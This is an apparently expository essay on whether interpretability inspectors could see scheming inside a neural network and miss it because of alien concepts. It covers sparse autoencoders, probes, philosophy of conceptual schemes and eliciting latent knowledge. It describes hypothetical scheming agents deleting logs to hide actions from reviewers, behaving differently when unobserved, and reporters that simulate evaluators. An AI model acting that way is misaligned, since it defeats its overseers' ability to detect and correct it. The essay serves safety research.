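# Alien Concepts and Ontology Mismatch: Could Inspectors See Scheming Inside a Network and Not Recognize It?

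## What inspectors see inside a network, and the argument that they could miss scheming

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside neural networks. It is needed because engineers choose the data and the training procedure, but training sets billions of internal numbers that hardly anyone can read. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes an "interpretability gap" between what models do and what people understand about how they do it.

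Researchers look inside networks partly for safety. A model that was working against the people in charge of it could behave well whenever they tested it, so good behavior in a test would prove little. Its internal computation might still reveal the scheming, but only if inspectors, meaning researchers or auditors with full access to a model's internals, could recognize it. They might fail to if capable models reason in alien concepts, that is, distinctions that a model uses in its computation and that have no close human counterpart. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, call these "xeno-representations" and treat their existence as an open empirical question. If they exist, inspectors might record the computation they were looking for without recognizing it as scheming.

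### Activations and features

A language model splits text into tokens, pieces about the length of a short word, and passes each one through a stack of layers. At every layer and token position, the network computes a list of numbers called an activation, which has thousands of entries in a large model. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in, so the activation after layer 20 is the token's original encoding plus the outputs of the first 20 layers. Inspectors can copy all of these numbers exactly, for any input, but they have difficulty working out what the numbers mean.

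Taken one at a time, the numbers mean little. A single neuron, the unit that produces one such number, often responds strongly to several things that seem to have nothing to do with each other. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns in activations that respond to some regularity in the input or the computation. Often a feature is a direction. If the activation h is an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions, the feature is another arrow, φ, and the length of the shadow that h casts on φ measures how strongly the feature is present. On this picture an activation is roughly a weighted sum of features,

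h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

with most of the weights at zero for any given input. The picture is an approximation. Some features have a curved shape, and Pierucci and colleagues cite work in which researchers found that models had arranged the weekdays and the months in circles.

The usual explanation for neurons with several roles is superposition. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles. A network can therefore store many more features than it has dimensions, with some interference between them that stays low as long as few features are active at once. Each neuron then takes part in many features. Barez and colleagues point out that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, since neurons can end up with several roles even in a network that has enough neurons to give each feature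 its own.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders, steering and ablation

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to detect one property they chose in advance. To build a probe for negative sentiment, they label passages as negative or not, record the activations for each passage, and fit a weight for each number in the activations so that the weighted sum separates the two groups. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it, because activations can carry information from earlier steps that no later layer reads. The probe may also be detecting something that merely tends to occur with the property.

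A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no labels. It is a second network, which learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few features from a large dictionary. Its encoder turns the activation h into a much longer list z that consists almost entirely of zeros, and its decoder rebuilds an approximation ĥ from z. Training minimizes

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the first term is the error in the rebuilt activation, the second grows with the total size of the entries in z, and the constant λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and having few active features. For a large model the dictionary can run to millions of entries. Each comes out of training with a number and no name. People, or other models, attach a label afterwards by looking at the inputs on which the feature fires most strongly.

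Researchers use steering and ablation to change a running model's activations and see how its behavior changes. Steering adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations, and ablation removes whatever part of the activations lies along that direction. Arditi and colleagues did both with a direction for refusal, in an experiment that Barez and colleagues use as a worked example. Removing the direction made models refuse much less, and adding it made them refuse more. Such a result is good evidence that a feature influences behavior. If ablation changes nothing, that is weaker evidence that the feature has no influence, since the network may hold the same information elsewhere.

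### What it takes to call a computation scheming

A model is scheming when it covertly pursues goals that its overseers would reject. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, count a model as scheming only if it both pursues a bad goal and hides that it is doing so. They searched more than 183,000 transcripts that users had posted on X and found 698 incidents of scheming or closely related behavior between October 2025 and March 2026, none of them catastrophic. Some researchers define the term more narrowly. The annotators' guide in *SchemeArena* (2026), a stress test for AI agents, requires both deliberate hiding and a long-term goal of self-protection or gaining power.

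The incidents on X came to light through text that anyone could read. Evidence from inside a network would have to take a different form. Suppose a coding agent deletes a log file. It may have done so because the disk was full, or because the log recorded something it had done against its instructions and a reviewer was due to read it. The command is the same in both cases. To call the computation behind the command scheming, an inspector has to establish that it served some goal, that the overseers would reject this goal, and that the agent deleted the file to hide its contents from the reviewer.

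That last step requires the network to represent the reviewer, or at least what the reviewer would come to believe. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a taxonomy of deception by language models, lists the abilities that strategic deception requires: representing one's own situation (such as whether this is a test), choosing actions by their expected consequences, and representing what others believe. Inspectors could get part of the proof from an ablation, in which they remove the agent's representation of the reviewer. If the agent then stops deleting the file, even though the disk is as full as before, the housekeeping explanation looks weak.

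Even so, goals and beliefs are hard to attribute to a network. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) calls the case for worrying about scheming "intrinsically intentional", because something with no beliefs cannot really mislead anyone. Yet a language model's beliefs shift easily with context, and when a researcher rewrites the prompt to change them, the model may just start to play a role. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on scheming to the search for language in apes, objects that many studies attribute beliefs and preferences to models without findings that justify doing so. One of its examples is a paper whose title states that models "often know when they are being evaluated", although the models were only shown transcripts and asked whether these came from an evaluation.

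*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that an experiment can uncover a causal mechanism for deception and still leave open whether the objective behind it belongs to the model itself or came from its training, its prompt or the software around it. The distinction matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know whether models have intentions of their own, but less to an inspector trying to stop a harmful action, who would want to detect the computation either way.

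### Locating a structure and interpreting it

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe two ways to study a network. Researchers can start from a human concept and look for components that match it, as they do with a probe. Or they can break the network into components, form a hypothesis about what each component does, and test it. Sharkey and colleagues call the second approach reverse engineering, and they think it is necessary partly because models may have a "potentially alien cognition" with concepts that nobody would have thought to look for.

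Researchers who start from the network can locate an internal structure and measure its effects without being able to interpret it, or say in human terms what it represents. Pierucci and colleagues regard a representation as experimentally identified once researchers can specify how to find it, reproduce its pattern of activity and intervene on it with stable effects. These steps don't require a descriptive name for the representation, so a serial number is enough to label it.

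In a hypothetical case, inspectors train a sparse autoencoder on the coding agent's activations and find feature 4,117. It fires a few tokens before certain tool calls, the commands by which the agent runs programs and changes files. When the inspectors remove the feature, those calls change. The agent writes to a different folder, splits one command into two, or runs a check it would otherwise have skipped. The effect also appears on new tasks, and removing random directions of the same size does not produce it.

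The inspectors have located the feature about as well as anyone could wish, but they can't say what it tracks. "Risky commands" covers some of the cases, but the feature is at zero for the riskiest command in the set and fires before a harmless directory listing. "Unfinished work" and "someone is waiting" do no better. Each guess fits a handful of examples, but nobody can state a rule that predicts the next one. Feature 4,117 may track something dull about file systems that programmers never needed a word for, or it may be part of what makes the agent act differently when a check is unlikely, and the measurements so far fit both explanations.

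The inspectors of feature 4,117 are already looking at the feature but don't recognize it, which is a different problem from not having looked. Barez and colleagues imagine a case of the second problem, in which a safety team reports finding no deception circuit after examining 30 percent of a model's computation, when the circuit could be in the other 70 percent. That team can at least examine the rest.

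### The argument in four premises

The worry about alien concepts is that a scheme could run through structures like this one. As an argument it goes:

1. A capable model may scheme by means of alien concepts.
2. Inspectors recognize scheming only by relating a computation to human concepts.
3. No translation or training would supply the inspectors with the missing concept.
4. No method that skips interpretation would flag the computation.

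Therefore inspectors could observe the scheming computation and not recognize it.

Premise 1 requires that the model represent the scheme itself in alien concepts. A model might have thousands of alien concepts for predicting punctuation and still, if it schemed at all, use familiar concepts such as reviewers and secrets to do so. Pierucci and colleagues sketch how a scheme could instead involve an internal variable that combines oversight, future states, the available tools, uncertainty and progress on the task in one distinction, with no compact analogue in human psychology. The resulting action might look like compliance or any other familiar behavior, even though the variable that selected it matched none of the words inspectors had for it.

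The second premise generalizes from how inspectors work now. Probes need labels, and safety tests cover deception, power seeking or deliberate underperformance because people could describe these beforehand and write scenarios to elicit them. Scheming is also defined by human concepts (a goal, an overseer, concealment). On this premise, an inspector who cannot connect a computation to any of these concepts has no grounds for calling it scheming, however well they have measured it.

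People can learn concepts they lack, but premise 3 is that the inspectors would not learn this one, even with a tool that turns activations into words, an explanation from the model, or long practice with examples. The concept could still be learnable in principle, because the argument only requires that the inspectors fail to learn it before the scheme succeeds.

Premise 4 deals with alarms that work even if no one understands what set them off. Barez and colleagues mention monitors of this type, which flag activations that fall outside a baseline recorded during normal behavior. A flag would give inspectors reason to stop the agent and investigate even if they didn't know what feature 4,117 tracks, and for the purposes of the conclusion that counts as recognizing the danger.

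None of the four premises follows from the others, so someone can deny any one of them, grant the other three, and reject the conclusion. For example, someone might accept that models scheme in alien concepts no human could ever learn, but expect an anomaly detector to catch them. All four premises must also be true of the same computation in the same model. A model with an untranslatable concept in a circuit for protein structure and a scheme in plain human terms elsewhere would not be the feared case. Although the premises are logically independent, their probabilities may be correlated. A model foreign enough to scheme in alien concepts probably also has concepts that are harder to teach, so multiplying four separately estimated probabilities could understate the risk.

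## What it means for a concept to have no human counterpart

A concept can lack a human counterpart in weaker or stronger senses. Premise 3, that no translation or training would supply the counterpart, is plausible for only some of these senses.

### Four grades of unfamiliarity

The mildest case is a lexical gap, where people have the concept but their own language has no word for it. Russian speakers have to choose between *goluboy* for lighter blue and *siniy* for darker blue, while English speakers can call both "blue." English speakers still see the difference and say "light blue" when it matters. Pierucci and colleagues use this example to distinguish having a word from having a representation. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, mention harder cases, such as the Dutch *gezelligheid*, a warmth and coziness in company, and the Korean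 *jeong*, an affection that develops only over time and can include some hate. Neither has a one-word English equivalent, but a sentence or two conveys most of the meaning.

An unformed concept is one that nobody has yet but that people could learn. In 1850 no physicist thought of two events as simultaneous for one observer and not for another, but students now learn this in their first course on relativity. The chess strategies that grandmasters learned from the program AlphaZero, which Hewitt and colleagues describe as "alien, but learnable", are another example. Being new doesn't by itself make a concept impossible to learn. Pierucci and colleagues point out that anyone can understand a mermaid or a centaur, because people already have the parts and know how to combine them.

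An unwieldy regularity can be stated exactly, but the statement is too long to be useful for thinking. Suppose that feature 4,117, which the inspectors found in their coding agent, turns out to follow a rule with 3,000 clauses about file sizes, folder depths, last edit times and other properties. A person could check any one case against the rule in an afternoon, but nobody could keep the whole rule in mind or see what its clauses have in common. Hewitt and colleagues accept that ordinary words may be enough to describe any machine concept, though the description may be cumbersome. They compare this to people having to describe a house every time they want to mention one, and they propose coining new words for machine concepts instead.

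The strongest grade is an unteachable distinction, for which no description lets a person classify new cases. In a hypothetical example from Pierucci and colleagues, several of a model's internal states seem unrelated but have nearly the same effect on later computation. Researchers can confirm this by swapping one state for another, but they can't identify the property that makes the states equivalent. They can only guess whether a new state belongs with the others until they run the same experiment on it.

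Adversarial inputs may offer the nearest real candidates for a concept with no human counterpart. Changing one meaningless word in a prompt can drastically alter a model's response, and Hewitt and colleagues observe that nobody yet knows how to reason about why. It is unclear whether such cases reflect a concept or just a flaw in the model.

People also make many distinctions that they can't describe. Most can recognize a friend's voice on the telephone, but couldn't write instructions that would let a stranger do it. So a distinction is unteachable only if people can't learn it from any description or from practice with labeled examples. If practice works, the concept was merely unformed.

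### Which grades would support premise 3

A lexical gap doesn't support premise 3, because a short explanation closes it. Unformed concepts can support the premise if they take too long to learn. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* imagines a present-day physicist who arrives in the year 500 with some electronics and tries to explain how they work. People then were capable of learning physics, but they would have needed years of mathematics first. Inspectors with two weeks before a model's release might likewise be capable of learning its concepts but not have enough time.

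The essay's guess is also that alien concepts are unlikely among ordinary perceptual categories such as dogs and tables, because there may be no better way to predict what people will call a dog than to use the features people use. They would be expected in fundamental physics and mathematics, where human concepts have changed a great deal since ancient Greece, and among concepts invented for a particular activity, like the pawn in chess. But people can learn relativity and chess, so these examples suggest that an advanced model would have many concepts people have not formed, and give much less reason to expect concepts people could not be taught.

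An unwieldy regularity supports premise 3 only if no shorter statement captures the part that makes the computation dangerous. Suppose 2,900 of the 3,000 clauses concern the layout of folders and the other 100 concern whether a reviewer is due to look at the files. An inspector who found those 100 would have good reason to worry and could ignore the rest.

A distinction that inspectors cannot learn would support the premise directly, but only if that distinction is what makes the computation a scheme. If they can tell that a variable responds to surveillance and controls what the agent deletes, they know enough to step in, even if they cannot learn its exact boundaries.

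### Other reasons why a network is hard to read

An inspector may fail to understand an activation even when the concepts involved are familiar. Superposition can make a single neuron look meaningless because several features share it, but those features may be as ordinary as "Paris" and "past tense". An unexpected shape is not evidence of an alien concept either, since a model may arrange concepts as familiar as the days of the week in a circle.

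Pierucci and colleagues treat three things as independent: the form of a representation, whether other models share it, and whether people can interpret it. Two separately trained models could learn the same distinction that no person can understand, and a representation found in only one model could just mean "plural noun". The paper is similarly cautious about points in activation space. A midpoint always exists between a model's representation of love and its representation of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, because any two lists of numbers have an average. The midpoint is interesting only if the model computes with it in some stable way.

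Deliberate encoding is a different problem. Barez and colleagues warn that capable models may learn to store information in ways that resist analysis, for instance by spreading a computation over many components or hiding information in entangled representations. The hidden content could still be as plain as "the reviewer is away until Monday". Inspectors would already have the concepts to understand it but would need a way to decode it.

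Mere complexity is harder to distinguish from an alien concept. Nobody could follow a payroll program for a million employees from beginning to end, but each step deals with wages, taxes or dates. The program is long because it has many steps, whereas an unwieldy regularity is long because a single variable needs a very long definition. The border is not sharp, since the regularity would start to look like ordinary complexity if someone found sensible headings for the 3,000 clauses.

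### Model distinctions, human concepts and the remainder

Hewitt and colleagues picture two overlapping sets, M for the concepts that machines have and H for the concepts that humans have. Each set contains some concepts that the other lacks, and the machine concepts that humans lack make up the region M − H. They suggest that this region might include whatever general idea lay behind AlphaGo's move 37, which surprised experts in the program's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

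Pierucci and colleagues use the same letters for something different. Their M contains every distinction that one particular model represents and uses, and their H is the part of M that people can adequately relate to concepts available to them. H is therefore a subset of M, and human concepts that the model lacks do not appear at all. What remains,

X = M − H,

is the set of xeno-representations.

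The two remainders contain different things. For Hewitt and colleagues, AlphaZero's chess strategies were in M − H until grandmasters learned them. Pierucci and colleagues set a stricter standard, which excludes scientific ideas that people were unlikely to think of but can understand once someone states them. But they don't apply it consistently. Their list of hypothetical xeno-representations runs from nearly familiar to very remote, and it starts with the "echoid", which makes words far apart in a text more likely to share some feature of spelling. They grant that people could describe this regularity completely, which by their definition should place it in H. That definition depends heavily on the word "adequately", for which they give no threshold.

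Sorting concepts into sets also makes having a human counterpart all-or-nothing, when it may be a matter of degree. OpenAI researchers reported in 2017 that a single neuron in one of their models tracked the sentiment of a text fairly well. Hewitt and colleagues would call what it tracks sentiment_M, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in systematic ways, and they expect the same of most concepts that humans and machines appear to share. If a counterpart had to match exactly, M − H would contain nearly every concept in the model. Most of these would pose no problem for inspectors, who could still recognize a concept of sentiment that differed from theirs on a few film reviews in every hundred. The worry about scheming is therefore about concepts that lack even a close human counterpart.

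### Counting properties and descriptions

Pierucci and colleagues give a five-step counting argument that a network's states have far more possible properties than people could ever describe.

1. Let Z be the set of all possible states of the network at a given point in processing, where each state is an activation z = (z₁, …, zₘ).
2. A property divides the states into those that have it and those that don't, so every property corresponds to a subset of Z. "The model is representing Paris" picks out one subset. An arbitrary scatter of states is another.
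3. A description is a finite string of symbols, whether in English, mathematics or computer code. With a finite alphabet, all such strings fit into one endless list, the shortest first and in alphabetical order within each length. The descriptions are therefore countable, and they pick out at most countably many properties.
4. If Z is infinite, no list can contain all its subsets. Take any list of properties P₁, P₂, P₃, … and any sequence of different states s₁, s₂, s₃, … Define a new property D by letting D contain sₙ exactly when Pₙ does not. D disagrees with P₁ about s₁, with P₂ about s₂, and so on down the list, so D is missing from it.
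5. Some properties of the network's states therefore have no finite description.

Step 4 is a version of Cantor's theorem, and it relies on treating activations as real numbers with unlimited decimals. Computers store activations with finite precision, so an actual network has a finite number N of possible states. It has 2^N properties, because each state either has a given property or lacks it. Each property can in principle be described by listing the states that have it. Pierucci and colleagues conclude that for real networks the gap concerns the length of descriptions.

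Even a very small network has far more properties than short descriptions can express. Twenty units that can each be on or off have 2^20 = 1,048,576 joint states. Each property corresponds to a set of those states, so there are 2^1,048,576 properties, a number with 315,653 digits. There are fewer than 2^101 descriptions of up to 100 bits, a number with 31 digits. Longer descriptions hardly help. A complete table that marks each state as in or out of the set takes 1,048,576 bits, about 131 kilobytes, and more than 99 percent of the properties have no description even ten bits shorter.

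The arithmetic is right, but it gives almost no reason to expect alien concepts, because nearly all of these properties are arbitrary sets of states that the network never uses. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge this, and they count a structure as a representation only if it reliably tracks some regularity and takes part in the computation. Just a tiny fraction of the properties can pass that test. If the later part of the network has 1,000 weights of 16 bits each, those weights have 2^16,000 possible settings. Across all the settings that training might produce, one output unit could therefore respond to at most 2^16,000 of the 2^1,048,576 properties.

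Inspectors also already have a finite description of whatever property the network does use, because the weights file determines what the later layers do with any given state. So nothing that a model computes is indescribable in the sense of step 5. But the file may be useless to a person who wants to know what a feature means, so the definition of an unteachable distinction requires a description that lets a person classify new cases.

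The same count applies to a brain. Twenty neurons that are each firing or silent have 2^20 joint states and 2^1,048,576 properties, and so do twenty light switches. That is no reason to think that the switches have concepts beyond human understanding, or that people have millions of thoughts they could never share. Counting strings of symbols is also the wrong way to measure human concepts, because people have concepts for which they could write no usable string, such as the friend's voice on the telephone.

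Pierucci and colleagues make a more modest argument that bears on actual models. Mathematicians have proved that neural networks can approximate very broad classes of functions, and none of these theorems requires a network's intermediate steps to make sense to people. Training on human writing should produce a large overlap with human concepts, but not necessarily a complete one. One objection is that researchers keep finding familiar concepts inside models. Pierucci and colleagues reply that most of the methods search for familiar concepts, and they compare the situation to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen signs of extraterrestrial life in so large a universe. The reply is fair, but researchers would also keep finding familiar concepts if M − H were small.

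### Whether an untranslatable way of thinking makes sense

Some philosophers doubt that the strongest kind of alienness is coherent. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, discusses the claim that different cultures or periods organize experience by different systems of categories, or conceptual schemes. He ties schemes to languages, so that people share a scheme if someone can translate between their languages. A completely alien scheme would belong to a language that nobody could translate into ours. Davidson doubts that an observer could recognize it as a language, because hearing noises as speech requires attributing finely distinguished beliefs and intentions to the speaker, and the observer probably couldn't do that without translating the words.

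Defenders of alien schemes can answer that a scheme is whatever organizes experience or fits the evidence, translatable or not. Davidson rejects both versions. A person can organize a closet by arranging the shoes and shirts in it, but would not know what to do if told to organize the closet itself and leave the shoes and shirts alone. A language that organizes anything must likewise pick out things to organize, and if these include losing a button or stubbing a toe, the language is already very like our own. As for fitting the evidence, a theory that fits all possible evidence is simply true, so an alien scheme would have to be "largely true but not translatable". Davidson holds that nobody understands truth, as applied to a language, apart from translation. In the logician Alfred Tarski's account, which Davidson takes as the best guide, a theory of truth for a language must yield for each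 of its sentences s a statement of the form

s is true if and only if p

where p is s itself or a translation of s into the language of the theory. For an untranslatable sentence there would be nothing to put in place of p.

Davidson also considers reaching an alien language through an intermediary. Suppose people can translate Saturnian, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, which people cannot. Davidson asks how anyone would know that the Saturnians were translating Plutonian and not doing something else. Inspectors would have the same difficulty if they asked a model they understood to explain the activations of one they didn't.

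Even if all this is right, it does not rule out the worry about scheming. Davidson allows that one language may contain predicates that match none in another, and that people can make sense of such gaps when they are local, against "a background of generally successful translation". A language model that writes fluent English provides plenty of that background. A scheme that depended on one untranslatable distinction could still escape the inspectors, even if the rest of the model's thinking were ordinary.

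His treatment of partial failure is more troublesome for inspectors. When a ketch sails by and a companion admires the "handsome yawl", the companion may have mistaken the ketch for a yawl or may use the word "yawl" differently. Davidson argues that there is no general principle for deciding whether such a difference is in beliefs or in concepts. Feature 4,117 raises the same puzzle. It fires before a harmless directory listing, so it might stand for something other than risk, or it might stand for risk and the model is wrong about directory listings. It may therefore be very hard to establish that a concept is alien, but inspectors who can't tell an alien concept from a misapplied familiar one still can't read the feature.

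Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, give two reasons why Davidson's method of interpretation might yield no translation. First, an observer could see that a creature was sorting objects intelligently but find no human category that sorted them the same way. Second, the method has to start from beliefs, desires or rational action, and an AI system may have none of these. Inspectors can also intervene on a network's internal states, an option Davidson did not consider, but they would still have to argue that a structure with stable effects amounts to a concept.

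Thomas Nagel's *What is it like to be a bat?* (1974) replies more directly to the idea that what people cannot express makes no sense. It argues that perceiving by sonar has a definite character for a bat, and that humans can have good reason to believe there are facts about this experience even though they cannot imagine it from the bat's point of view. Nagel distinguishes such facts from those that people merely haven't reached yet. Infinite numbers would have existed even if the Black Death had killed everyone before Cantor discovered them, but there may also be facts that humans could never grasp because their minds cannot form the concepts. This is close to the difference between an unformed concept and an unteachable one.

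Nagel's bat is a less useful model of the inspectors' problem, because the facts he calls inaccessible are about what an experience is like for the bat. A zoologist who will never know this can still find out which echoes a bat tells apart and predict which moth it will chase. Inspectors need the zoologist's kind of knowledge. They could identify a variable that made an agent behave differently when no one was watching without knowing what, if anything, it was like to be the agent.

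### Shared data, different boundaries

Two minds can also agree on every case they have seen and still use different concepts. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to make this point. Something is grue if it is green and observed before some future time t, or blue and not observed before t. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so a speaker who uses "grue" and a speaker who uses "green" will agree about all of them but disagree about the emeralds dug up after t.

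When researchers label a feature from the inputs that activate it most, a label such as "refusal" may fit a thousand examples and fail on the next batch, because the feature follows a boundary that none of the thousand tested. Barez and colleagues add that several accounts of a mechanism can fit the same observed causal relationships, so calling a feature a "borzoi detector" partly reflects a human choice. Interventions rule out some labels but don't always leave just one.

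"Grue" takes one sentence to define and a minute to learn. Eklund, in *AI and Alien Languages*, grants that some predicates may be so grue-like that people could not learn them in practice, but does not call them alien, because they are still predicates and work in a sentence just as "green" does. Eklund reserves the word for languages with a different structure. One kind would build sentences from parts that belong to no familiar category, such as names or predicates. Another would describe the world without using sentences that are true or false. Eklund thinks such languages are possible, mainly because the arguments against them fail, but concedes that every proposed example may be open to doubt. For instance, "Socrates Plato" looks like a sentence with an alien structure until someone explains that placing two names side by side means that they name the same person.

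Cappelen and Dever use "alien" more broadly, and one of their examples covers several degrees of it. Lifespans in a community are falling, and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical, weather, crime and traffic records, finds the crucial factor, and identifies some instances of it: certain hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds, a recent high-pressure system. The factor might be a known disease, an undetected one, or something that matches no human category, simple or compound. Even in the last case, people know the system is classifying things. They could try to learn the category from further instances, or settle for the nearest concept of their own.

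The other example lacks this starting point. An AI system that makes maps is free to redesign its methods, and it gradually adopts unfamiliar geometries, projections that people find unnatural, and symbols whose meaning depends on all the other symbols. Eventually nobody can recognize the results as maps. A variable that worked like a coordinate on one of these maps would be awkward for current interpretability methods, which mostly label a feature by what it applies to. A list of the inputs that activate the variable might never reveal what it means.

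Naming such a variable would not help much. Cappelen and Dever imagine introducing the word "gloobish" for whatever feature an AI system picks out when its red light flashes. If the word only means "what the system picks out", it gives speakers nothing more than pointing at the light would. "Feature 4,117" is a label of this kind. To have the concept themselves, speakers would need to use "gloobish" for the property itself, and Cappelen and Dever are unsure what it would take for a human word to get its meaning from a machine in this way.

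They are more hopeful about what they call bridging, which means finding human content that corresponds to the alien content without being equivalent to it. "I am in pain" does not mean the same as "ouch", since one reports a pain and the other expresses it, but a listener who treats "ouch" as a report will still understand the speaker well enough. A description of a painting likewise leaves out most of what the painting shows but is accurate about the rest. If inspectors could learn this way that a variable depended partly on whether anyone was watching, they would have grounds to investigate the agent, even if they could not understand what else the variable tracked.

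## Eliciting latent knowledge when the model's ontology differs from ours

Inspectors who can't learn a model's concepts might train a translator that reads the model's activations and answers questions in ordinary language. They could then find out whether the model was hiding something without having to understand its individual features. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why such a translator is hard to train. The report, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, describes the task as getting a model to report what it knows about events that people can't observe, however training has shaped its internal workings.

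### The diamond in the vault

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond from thieves. It has too many sensors and moving parts for a person to operate, so an AI system operates it. The core of this system is the predictor, a network that takes camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show if the system carries them out. The system searches through many sequences and picks one whose predicted video looks good to people.

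Some action sequences look good on camera because they keep the diamond safe, but others would swap it for a fake or put a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict that the camera will still show a diamond after a thief has taken the real one, the predictor has to account for the picture, so its activations must somehow reflect that the diamond is gone. Extra cameras would help only until the search found a sequence that faked their footage too.

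Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a component that developers train to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" from the predictor's internal state. The goal is a direct translator, which answers from what the predictor has computed about the diamond itself. Training might instead produce a human simulator, which takes only the actions and the video from the predictor and answers as a person who saw them would. If a picture of the diamond hides an empty pedestal from the camera, the direct translator answers no and the human simulator answers yes.

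### Two reporters with the same training score

Suppose people label 1,000 recordings in which they can tell what happened. In 900 the diamond stays where it is, and in 100 a clumsy thief takes it in full view of the camera. Both reporters get all 1,000 right, because a person would conclude what actually happened. The system then produces 10 recordings in which the diamond is gone and hidden tampering has put a perfect picture of it in its place. The direct translator is still right about all 10, but the human simulator is wrong about them because a person would conclude that the diamond was still there.

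Training changes a network in response to its errors, and neither reporter made any on the 1,000 cases. Developers can't add the other 10 cases with correct labels, since nobody can tell that anything is wrong in them. If they add those cases with the labels people would give, the human simulator scores 1,010 out of 1,010 and the direct translator only 1,000, so training favors the wrong reporter. A few labeling mistakes among the original cases would also favor the human simulator. Even someone who had the true answers might be impressed by the human simulator, because it is right in 99 percent of the 1,010 cases, but its errors are all in the cases for which developers wanted a reporter.

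*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for training methods that do not distinguish between agents that all perform optimally in training. If the evaluator would be mistaken in some situation outside training, such a method may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator, even if all the training feedback was correct. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training, and they follow a pattern that an agent can learn, every fully capable agent simulates the evaluator.

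The theorem for perfect feedback shows that an outcome is possible, but not how likely it is. It also doesn't rule out methods that choose between reporters using something other than their answers, such as how they compute those answers.

### Two models of one world

Christiano's formal version of the problem shows where translation comes in. The human's model of the world has four parts:

W = (S, P, Ω, O)

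S is the set of possible histories of the world, described in human terms such as diamonds and thieves. P gives each history a probability. Ω is the set of possible observations, such as videos, and O states which observation each history would produce. The AI has its own model,

W′ = (S′, P′, Ω, O′)

whose histories might give the position of every particle and never mention a diamond. Both models share Ω because both have to account for the same camera.

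A function called Answer takes a question q and a probability distribution over human histories, and returns an answer in plain language. An ideal human reasoner who observes ω will give

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

where P(s | O(s) = ω) is the probability of each human history s, given that the history produces ω. For the AI to answer from its own knowledge, something has to connect its histories to human ones. Call this translation c, a function from S′ to S. The answer that developers want is

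IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

The AI works out in its own terms what probably happened, c translates the result into human terms, and Answer turns that into a sentence.

Suppose ω consists of a video with the diamond in place and 4,000 lines of commands to the vault, which a person can't follow. The human model assigns 99.9 percent probability to histories in which the diamond is really there. The AI's model covers what the commands do to the camera, and it assigns 98 percent probability to histories in which the camera is playing back a stored image and the diamond is gone. For the question "Is the diamond there?", IntendedAnswer then returns "almost certainly not", while HumanAnswer returns "yes".

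HumanAnswer doesn't contain c at all. A reporter can get from the AI's histories to human ones by a detour, in which it generates the observation that the AI's history would produce and then infers which human histories would explain it:

c*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′))

This method requires a copy of the human's P and O, but no account of how particles make up a diamond. If that copy is shorter than c, training that favors short solutions will favor this method. Christiano found this plausible but did not consider the argument solid, since nobody has measured the two lengths for a real pair of models.

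### The older problem of ontology identification

Researchers were looking for something like c before they began worrying about reporters. In 2011 Peter de Blanc described an "ontological crisis", which occurs when an agent adopts a better model of the world and its goal, defined in terms of the old model, no longer refers to anything definite. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, asked how to specify an agent that would use vast computing power to make as much diamond as possible. Diamond was a convenient goal because it seems to have an exact definition. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms.

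The definition is exact only for an agent that models the world as atoms. *Ontology identification* considers an agent that uses the physics of 1900 in our universe, which is nuclear and quantum-mechanical. If the agent improved its physics, its new model would contain protons, neutrons and electrons, but nothing labeled "carbon". A chemist would identify carbon as the nuclei with six protons. The agent could predict everything correctly and still not know what it was supposed to make, because its goal isn't defined in terms of protons, and the old definition doesn't settle whether nuclei with six, seven and eight neutrons all count.

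In the vault example, people need an answer about a diamond, which is separate from the question of the agent's goal. The translation is just as necessary but harder to write down, because training, not a programmer, produced the predictor's ontology. Christiano and colleagues considered the mismatch between atoms and everyday objects useful as a mental picture but unlikely in practice. They worried most about a messier mismatch, in which a model's variables are neither finer nor coarser versions of human ones and people might not recognize them as abstractions at all. They were very unsure how much this mattered, and thought it could be 50 percent or 5 percent of the remaining difficulty of eliciting latent knowledge.

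### Better labels and penalties

Christiano and colleagues tested ideas in a game between a builder, who proposes a training method, and a breaker, who describes a predictor for which the method would produce a bad reporter. One conceivable predictor is enough to defeat a method, because they want a method that works no matter what training produces. Their standard predictor is a Bayes net, a diagram whose arrows show which variables depend on which.

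The builder can begin by having a trusted person operate the vault, invent tricks that other people would miss, and label the recordings. This catches a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer. It doesn't catch a reporter that makes the best possible inferences using human concepts. Such a reporter could spot every trick a human operator might think of and still miss an attack based on physics no human knows.

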